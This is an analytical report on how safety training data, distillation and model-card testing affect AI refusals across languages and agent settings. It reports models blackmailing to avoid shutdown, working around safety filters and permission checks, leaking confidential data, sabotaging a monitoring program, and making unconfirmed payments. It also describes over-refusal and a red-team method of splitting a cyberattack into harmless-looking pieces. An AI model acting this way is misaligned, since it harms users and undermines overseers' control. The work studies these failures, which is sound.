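| Qwen3 4B | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% |

Phi-4 refused too much before training, so comparisons helped it in a way that extra refusals could not. But it also became less safe, with malicious instructions planted in tool results succeeding 39% of the time after training, up from 28% before.

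Before training, Qwen2.5 7B refused 74% of harmful tasks in the MOSAIC experiment, compared with 21.6% in the AgentAlign experiment. Most of that difference probably comes from MOSAIC's instructions and refusal tool. Adding them to GPT-4o without any training raised its refusals of harmful tasks from 0% to 92%, although it also refused 19% of harmless tasks. Developers should try adding such instructions and a refusal tool before paying for data.

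The training gains are less certain than they appear in the table. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the training of Qwen2.5 7B six times, the model refused between 75% and 94% of harmful tasks. The version trained with simple labels refused 79%, within that range, so the advantage of comparisons over labels on this measure could be due to chance.

### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They priced a human pair at $1.30 and a synthetic pair at one to two cents, so $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic pairs on helpfulness. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, then had another model compare their answers with reference answers.

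Most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars' worth. After that, results levelled off or got worse. On helpfulness, one model's answers beat the reference 87.6% of the time at best, but only 79.4% after training on $1,000 of synthetic data. Human data did little for most of the models at these budgets. At $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, human data overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness in two of the three models, but it never did so on summarization.

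The plateau probably came early because one model with 8 billion parameters wrote all the synthetic examples and another model labelled them, so later examples may have contained little that was new. Human preferences inferred from Reddit votes left all three models less helpful than they were before training.

The study didn't measure refusal, and its averages would predict it poorly. A model can win most comparisons on everyday requests even if its training data contains nothing about self-harm in Hausa. For safety, such a gap could matter more than a small improvement everywhere else.

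Some of the findings probably still apply to refusals, which should also be cheap to generate as long as the generator will write the harmful requests. The benefit of adding refusals may level off even sooner, since 80 short ones were enough to change how some agents behaved in the experiment by Nawal and colleagues. If a lack of variety causes the plateau, a developer who has spent a few hundred dollars on one generator should try a different source of requests before buying more from the same one.

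That source could be people. But when Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic data, spending 95–99% of it on human data, the mixtures nearly always did worse than the better source alone. Both parts of the mixture covered the same general tasks, though. The study didn't test adding a few hundred human examples written to fill a known gap, which a safety team would be more likely to do.

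### Copying a teacher's refusals

The most obvious way to generate refusals is to collect them from a safer model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AgentAlign, tried this in ten languages in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They put about 28,000 prompts to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three smaller models on its answers, a process called distillation. They tested the trained models on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages missing from the training data. The table shows the share of all prompts that got an unsafe answer.

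| Student | Before | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Gemma's rate rose by 16.6 points, although the teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts. The increase in Llama could be due to chance, but repeated runs confirmed the increases in the other two models. Three larger students also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

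The team's best-supported explanation is that many of the teacher's answers weren't plain refusals. About a third were what the team calls boundary answers, which might discuss controversial history or steer carefully through an unsafe role play. A small model that copies these answers may learn to engage with dangerous prompts without learning where the teacher stopped. When the team trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start, and Gemma's rise was less than half as large.

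Zhang and colleagues also suggest that narrow training made the students forget some of their earlier safety training. All three did lose 5 to 8 points on a mathematics test. But training on the simple refusals lowered the mathematics scores about as much while making two of the students safer, so general forgetting can't be the whole explanation. A third suggestion, that the students amplified the teacher's weaknesses, has little evidence beyond the teacher's 3.1% unsafe rate.

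Part of the increase in Qwen's unsafe replies may reflect better Swahili rather than a loss of safety. Before training, 87% of its Swahili replies were irrelevant or incoherent. After training, that share fell, and the share of unsafe replies rose by a similar amount. The unsafe rate is calculated over all prompts, so it could have risen simply because more of the replies were relevant and coherent.

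The success of the simple refusals also needs checking, because the study measured unsafe answers and mathematics but not whether the students had started to refuse harmless questions. This is a risk when the training data contains thousands of short refusals and no set of harmless requests to balance them, as in the Singlish experiment by Lim and colleagues.

### Hostile records with the hostility removed

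*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write about 1,000 records of agents at work, in which some of the steps were hostile. In one record, an agent assigned to analyse students' quiz results also slowed down a program that monitored the campus printers. Other agents shut down a rival's process or used resources without permission. The experiment trained Llama 3.3 70B on these records, which had nothing to do with leaks, and then placed it in a fictional workplace where it could leak confidential information.

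| Training records | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Harmless records by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Hostile records, with the hostile actions removed | 24.6% |
| Hostile records | 24.9% |

Removing the hostile actions made almost no difference. About 11 points of the 20-point rise also appeared with records that Gemini had written as harmless from the start. The other 9 seem to come from asking Gemini for hostile behaviour, even though the hostile actions were later removed.

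Nobody knows which feature of the data caused the effect. The tool names gave no hint of bad intent, but hostile instructions may have influenced which tools the generator chose or the order it used them in. One could test this by replacing the names with random synonyms and seeing whether the leaks persist. Filtering could also matter, because it removed steps the agent had taken and left gaps that the records written as harmless don't have.

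The effect was also narrow. The trained models showed no scheming in a different set of tests, and blackmail stayed below 3%. The leak figures come from one model and one version of the test prompt, so other wordings could give quite different rates.

AgentAlign avoids the most obvious form of this problem because its harmful examples end in refusals and its agents never carry out the hostile plan. But the harmless records that Mistral-Large generated could still have side effects. A developer could test for them by training a model on the harmless records alone and measuring leaks before adding refusals.

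### Refusing tools that are there

*Small agents should know what their tools do* describes a small agent that stopped calling its tools because it had learned from refusals in public training data. Its developers had trained Qwen3-4B partly on public tool-use data, and hundreds of those examples contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". On a standard test of simple tool calls, the trained agent's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. For 255 of the 374 simple requests it answered without calling a tool, it said it lacked the tool it had just been given.

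The phrases were presumably accurate in their original conversations, where the right tool was missing. The small model seems to have learned the phrases but not the condition that made them accurate. The developers' own tests did not reveal this, because the agent succeeded at more than 99% of tasks similar to those in its training data.

Removing about 1,750 public examples with such phrases, along with some other changes to the mix, restored accuracy to 84.8%, but the agent then declined too rarely. The original model had correctly declined 88.8% of requests that none of the available tools could serve. The agent trained on the filtered data declined only 75.0% of them, because the filtering had also removed examples of when to decline.

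The developers then made better examples by taking real requests and replacing the tools that could fulfil them with others on a similar topic. They used the original model's refusals as the correct answers. After training on 1,500 of these examples, the agent held back 89.6% of the time and still made its simple calls. But in a simulated shop, it made 64 payments, refunds or cancellations without asking the customer to confirm, compared with 24 before this change and 7 for the original model. Learning to decide more sharply between acting and declining seems to have made the agent less likely to ask first.

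These refusals concerned missing tools, not harm. But AgentAlign also trains agents to choose between acting and refusing, so it could have the same side effect. A safety team should therefore count unconfirmed payments and deletions as well as refusals.

### Better generators and human checks

A better generator may help with some of these failures. Harmless records generated by Claude led to fewer leaks than those generated by Gemini, although the difference was barely statistically significant. Banerjee and colleagues think that a more capable generator might raise the point at which synthetic data stops helping. However, more capable generators often have stronger safety training, so they may soften harmful requests or decline to write them.

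Human reviewers can catch obvious mistakes. Three people reviewed 100 of AgentAlign's requests, and 93 got approval from at least two of them. If that rate holds for all of the roughly 14,700 generated requests, about 1,000 are illogical or have the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues recommend more manual review for commercial use. But reading the data would probably not have revealed the cause of the leaks, because the filtered records looked ordinary. A developer has to train a model on the data and test how it behaves to find that kind of problem.

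### Harms the generator does not recognise

AgentAlign tends to remove the harmful requests that its own models miss. It drops a harmful request if the checking model classifies it as harmless or if Claude 3.5 Haiku complies with it. These rules keep wrong answers out of the training set, but they also discard requests that could have corrected a blind spot. Such requests may be fairly common, since Haiku failed to refuse 13.6% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm.

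Student models aren't strictly limited by their teacher's blind spots. Functionary refused 88.6% of those tasks and Haiku refused 86.4%, a difference of only about four tasks.

A generator can also write about a harm it wouldn't recognise on its own if someone describes the harm first. A model might not flag the Filipino question about why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. If its instructions explained that schools have long excluded this group, it could probably write dozens of similar questions. AgentAlign's list of 64 harms serves the same purpose. But the models that check each generated request and write the refusal also need the explanation, or they may discard the request.

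People have to keep adding to such lists as agents change. *AgentDoG 1.5* reports that the original categories didn't cover an agent that bypasses a required approval or carries corrupted memory from one session to the next. The developers had to define these risks before their generator could produce examples of them.

Training by comparison could make a blind spot worse. If the judge misses the harm in both attempts, it will probably prefer the one that did the job better, and the agent will learn to cause that harm more competently. GPT-4o, the judge in MOSAIC, may well have such blind spots. When it acted as the agent with MOSAIC's instructions, it completed much of the work in the few harmful tasks it didn't refuse, and Agarwal and colleagues think it probably hadn't recognised them as harmful. However, a judge sees what the agent did, which can reveal a harm that the request concealed.

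Developers could use the requests that a pipeline like AgentAlign discards. When one model generates a request meant to be harmful and another classifies it as harmless, either the request is badly written or the second model failed to detect the harm. A Hausa speaker could sort a few hundred of these requests in a day and write refusals for the harmful ones. This wouldn't uncover harms that nobody had described to the generator. To find those, developers need people who can write requests from their own experience.

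## What laboratories report about new capabilities

Most experiments on safety gaps use small open models, because outsiders can retrain them. The companies behind the largest models seldom publish comparable experiments, but when they release a model, they publish safety results in a document called a model card or system card. These companies can afford safety data in dozens of languages, so a shortage of data is probably not the main cause of any gaps in their models.

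### Google's Gemini Flash cards

Between December 2025 and September 2026, Google published safety results for five versions of Gemini Flash, a cheaper line of Gemini models. The documents are Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and four from 2026: *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. Each compares a new model with its predecessor on automated tests of whether the models' answers follow Google's safety policies. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and negative numbers are improvements.

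| New model | Compared with | Text | Multilingual | Image to text | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

Models did better on multilingual safety than on text safety in two of the five releases and worse in three. The largest difference was for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which got 5.4 points worse on the multilingual test and improved by 0.4 points on the text test. Google DeepMind describes the multilingual decline as a slight regression.

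These figures cannot show how large the safety gap is, because the cards give only changes. Suppose Gemini 3.7 Flash failed 3% of the text tests and 4% of the multilingual ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash would then fail 2.6% and 9.4%, a gap of 6.8 points. If the older model had instead failed 20% of the multilingual tests, the new gap would be 22.8 points. Both cases are consistent with the card, and in both the gap grew by 5.8 points. That increase assumes that the text test is in English and that the two tests use the same requests, which the card doesn't establish.

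Google DeepMind keeps revising its tests and warns that the results aren't comparable with those in earlier cards, so adding up the columns doesn't show the overall change either. We can't conclude that the September regression cancels July's improvement of 5.45 points, although the two look almost exactly equal in size.

The zeros for images are also hard to interpret. The models may already pass nearly all of this test, in which case it can't measure further progress. The test may also be too easy, like the older image benchmarks in which the written question revealed the harm.

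Some of the multilingual regression may not be real. Google DeepMind reviewed the flagged answers by hand and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". But all five cards use the same sentence for losses ranging from 0.1 to 5.4 points, so it gives little idea of how many of the additional failures in September were genuine. Human testers found content safety similar to or better than that of Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the card doesn't name the languages they used.

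If the regression is real, a shortage of data probably didn't cause it. Gemini 3.8 Flash is based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the two models' cards only 20 days apart, so Google presumably still had all the multilingual safety data it had used for the older model. The new model improved mainly in software engineering and office work done by agents. Training for those tasks may have weakened its refusals outside English, as training on harmless tasks has done in smaller models.

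This explanation is an inference, because the card gives no cause. For training data, it refers to the card for 3.7 Flash, which refers to the card for 3.6 Flash, and so on for five steps back to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). A lack of data could still have contributed in a weaker sense, since more examples of refusals in other languages might have helped preserve the model's safety through the later training.

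### Inputs and actions without a figure

Gemini Flash accepts audio and video, and Google recommends it for agents, but the content-safety results in the five cards have no row for audio, video or tool calls. Google publishes separate cards for its dedicated speech models, but those cards don't establish how safe Flash is when a user sends it a recording.

Independent tests suggest that the missing rows could matter. Pan and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro was much less safe with three kinds of input than with one, and Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash leaked more secrets in speech than in writing. Neither team tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, but a card with results only for text and single images would not reveal this kind of weakness.

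The cards give more detail about dangerous capabilities. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind reports whether the model could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, manipulate people, or evade oversight. Those tests estimate how much damage the model could do, not how much more often it answers a harmful request in Bengali than in English.

Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for controlling robots, complied with its content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash. Those policies cover the content a model generates, but in experiments by Sun and colleagues, models that refused to write dangerous instructions often carried out the same task with a robot arm. Google DeepMind also reported large gains on tests more relevant to robots, which measure whether the model follows safety instructions and monitors people's safety. It refers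 readers to a separate technical report for its new tests of agents.

Google's reporting on its newest generation of models has become much longer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives about one page to model training and eight to safeguards against misuse. It divides its tests of what those safeguards cover into cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. None of the headings in the first 90 pages mentions languages, images or speech. This layout suggests that Google organizes its safety reporting around the worst possible harms rather than the settings in which a model might fail to refuse. Headings are a crude guide, though, since a chapter on cyberattacks could include tests in several languages.

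### Claude in seven languages

Anthropic publishes actual rates, which are more useful than changes in rates. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic tested the model on single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

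It ran the tests both through the API, which other companies use to build products on the model, and on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The API tests used no system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), while claude.ai's system prompt includes safety instructions. The table converts Anthropic's "harmless response rates" into rates of harmful answers.

| Model | Harmful answers, API | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
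|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Each of these figures combines all seven languages, which can hide a safety gap in one of them. If each language had the same number of prompts, an overall rate of 5.3% could mean 5.3% in every language, or 37% in Hindi and 0% in the other six. The truth is probably much closer to the first case, but Anthropic would have to publish separate rates to show it.

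The results also cover only seven major languages, none of which is among those where researchers have found the largest gaps, such as Hausa or Igbo. Developers can collect test prompts in Korean fairly easily, but the shortage of data in smaller languages affects testing as well as training. Nawal and colleagues found that an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted far more harmful tool calls in Igbo than in English, a difference that these tests could easily miss.

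Fable 5.1 did somewhat worse than the older models on the API, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request but add related practical details. In one case, it declined to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and many of them actively discouraged drug use, so the 5.3% figure probably overstates the danger. The model had trouble deciding which information about drugs to give, which has little to do with languages or modalities.

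Long conversations were harder for the model than single requests. On the API, it gave harmless answers to 99.9% of single harmful requests about child safety, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of the longer conversations. With the claude.ai system prompt, it did so in all of them. The single-request and conversation tests use different grading rules, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the improvement from adding the system prompt suggests the model already had most of the ability it needed and didn't always use it.

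Anthropic reports that, as an agent, the model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. It was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to believe a user who claimed, without proof, to have authorization. While monitoring its staff's use of the model, the company found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish a task. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses. Adding refusals to the training data might not prevent them, because they were not failures to refuse a harmful request.

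### When a laboratory blames its training data

Anthropic attributes one failure mainly to a gap in its safety training. Its paper *Agentic Misalignment* describes tests of models as agents in fictional workplaces. In some scenarios, the agent had a goal, faced being shut down and could discover compromising information about an employee. The researchers deliberately closed off the ethical ways to reach the goal. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

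The blackmail is relevant because the model had learned to behave well in conversations and then behaved badly with tools. It is not a safety gap in the strict sense, because nobody asked the model for blackmail and there is no matching request in plain chat.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident. Other training, such as that for coding, might have caused it. Or the safety training might not have covered situations like these, so the model fell back on habits from pretraining, perhaps learned from science fiction about dangerous machines. They concluded that the third was largely right. Nearly all the safety data Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat without tools.

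Adding examples of agents behaving well should have fixed the problem if missing examples were its only cause. The team tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring its average rate of misconduct in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Approximate size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the agent behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
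| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Chats in which it advises users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The result in the second row is surprising because the training scenarios closely resembled the tests and every example showed the right behaviour. The team produced the better examples in the next row by telling Claude to think about its ethics while writing its answers, and removed that instruction before training. The actions were still correct, but the answers also included reasons for them.

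The advice data worked just as well with a small fraction of the text, although it contained no tools and the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. Claude wrote the questions and answers, then rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting step, the misconduct rate was 19%, so nearly all the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

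Kutasov and colleagues also added descriptions of tools to safety training without changing the users' harmful requests. The tools were never useful for the task. Misconduct in the tests fell faster during this training, an effect they call "small but significant" in the results section and substantial in the introduction. They made the system prompts more varied at the same time, so the tool descriptions may not have caused the whole improvement.

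In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though these texts weren't in the form of a conversation. This fits the idea that the model had been relying on expectations from pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits the same explanation.

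The evidence for the team's diagnosis has a weak point. The researchers ruled out the other two explanations partly because behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, but those runs used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness. The improvement is good evidence that the safety training wasn't rewarding bad behaviour, but it can't show whether a much larger amount of training on coding and other tasks had caused the kind of damage that Hahm and colleagues found.

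The test scores of released models also need careful interpretation. In a shorter version of the article, Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Opus 4.5 and later models were not trained on near-copies of the test, so their scores are better evidence.

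Anthropic's safety data had a gap, but the material to fill it was not scarce. An existing Claude model could write it, and 3 million tokens is very little by the standards of model training. The hard part was finding out which examples would work. The result also suggests that safety data need not come from the new setting, at least for a capable model that has already had a lot of safety training. A small open model that has rarely seen a refusal might not learn to use tools safely from examples of ethical advice.

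### Instructions, filters and restricted access

Developers supplement training with other safeguards. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes safety filters and "conditional system instructions" that work outside the model. These measures can partly replace safety data, though their limits differ.

Instructions are the easiest safeguard to add. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a safety prompt that the company places before every conversation. It instructs the model not to answer requests that show a clear intention to commit crimes such as making weapons or hacking computers. Customers can add their own instructions after it. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 suggest that such a prompt can be very effective. Harmful answers fell from 5.3% on the API to 0.5% on claude.ai, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only about a third of a percentage point.

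A prompt mostly brings out behaviour that the model has already learned, which is probably why prompting did almost nothing for Ministral 8B before its AgentAlign training. A large developer may therefore be able to cover a new setting with a few sentences in a prompt, while a small one first has to buy or generate training data.

Anthropic's prompt also applies only on its own service. The company encourages businesses that use the API to write their own safety instructions. It adds other safeguards to the API, but a business that writes no safety instructions for its Hausa tutoring app can't assume it will match the 0.5% rate from claude.ai.

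Filters are useful when a single failure could be disastrous. Fable 5.1 has filters for dangerous requests about biology and cyberattacks. Anthropic has set the cyberattack filters to block some harmless requests too, so a filter can itself cause over-refusal.

Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get past Fable 5.1's cyberattack safeguards. They never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they split an attack into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, such as a security fix and a test for it. Four of those sessions led to a working attack, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. The filter faced the same kind of problem as when a harmless picture and a harmless question are dangerous together. More examples of openly harmful requests probably wouldn't solve it, because the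 requests to Fable 5.1 never included the target or the overall aim.

A filter also needs training data, because it has to recognize a harmful request in Hausa before it can block one. But recognizing harm is easier than answering well, and a developer can keep the same filter when replacing the model. Filters should therefore need less new data than refusals do.

The third substitute is to restrict who can use a capability. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organizations it has vetted. If few people can use a dangerous capability and the company knows who they are, it can rely less on the model to refuse.

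Developers can restrict some new capabilities more easily than others. They can switch off image input, delay a voice feature or leave out a payment tool until they have enough safety data. They can't easily switch off a language, because the model learns languages in pretraining and users can type whatever they like. A model will still answer in Igbo even if its developer doesn't officially support the language. The developer could detect and block Igbo, but that would also shut out people with harmless questions. Languages may therefore need safety data more than other new capabilities do, even though their speakers are often the smallest and least profitable group of users.

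### Priorities and release dates

The laboratories' documents partly support the view that priorities matter more than the supply of data. Google measured a 5.4-point multilingual regression in Gemini 3.8 Flash and released the model anyway. The model card says that child safety had to meet launch thresholds, but it mentions no such threshold for multilingual safety. Google may have checked the failures and reasonably decided that most were harmless, so this doesn't prove that it cared too little about users of other languages.

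Release schedules can also make data scarce for a company that could easily afford it. According to Google DeepMind's index, the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash appeared 23 and 20 days apart, about half the delivery time for human preference data in the contract Lambert described. If Google had discovered the regression shortly before release and ordered new data from native speakers, it would probably have had to delay the model. Synthetic data could have been ready within days, but checking its effects would also have taken time. It is unclear from the cards whether Google considered either option.

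An earlier dispute shows how easily outsiders can read too much into release timing. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, despite having promised governments that it would publish safety information. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the card was coming. When a short card did appear, Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that it suggested a "race to the bottom" on safety. He speculated that Google might not have finished its tests, but also offered the more innocent explanation that it might have finished them and decided to withhold the results until the model left preview.

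Anthropic had assumed that safety training in chat would be enough for agents, because it had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat. Neither deliberate neglect nor a shortage of data explains this mistake very well, since the company was already testing its models for misconduct during training and could generate the examples it needed. A developer can make the same mistake with a new language or a voice feature if it tests only the settings where it already has good data.

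Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing how often their models respond unsafely to the same requests in each language and kind of input, before and after each release, and how many safety examples they used for each. If a model became less safe in Swahili while the number of Swahili safety examples stayed the same, outsiders could rule out a new shortage of examples as the cause. If the languages with the fewest examples always had the largest safety gaps, even among languages the model knew equally well, missing data would be a much more convincing explanation.
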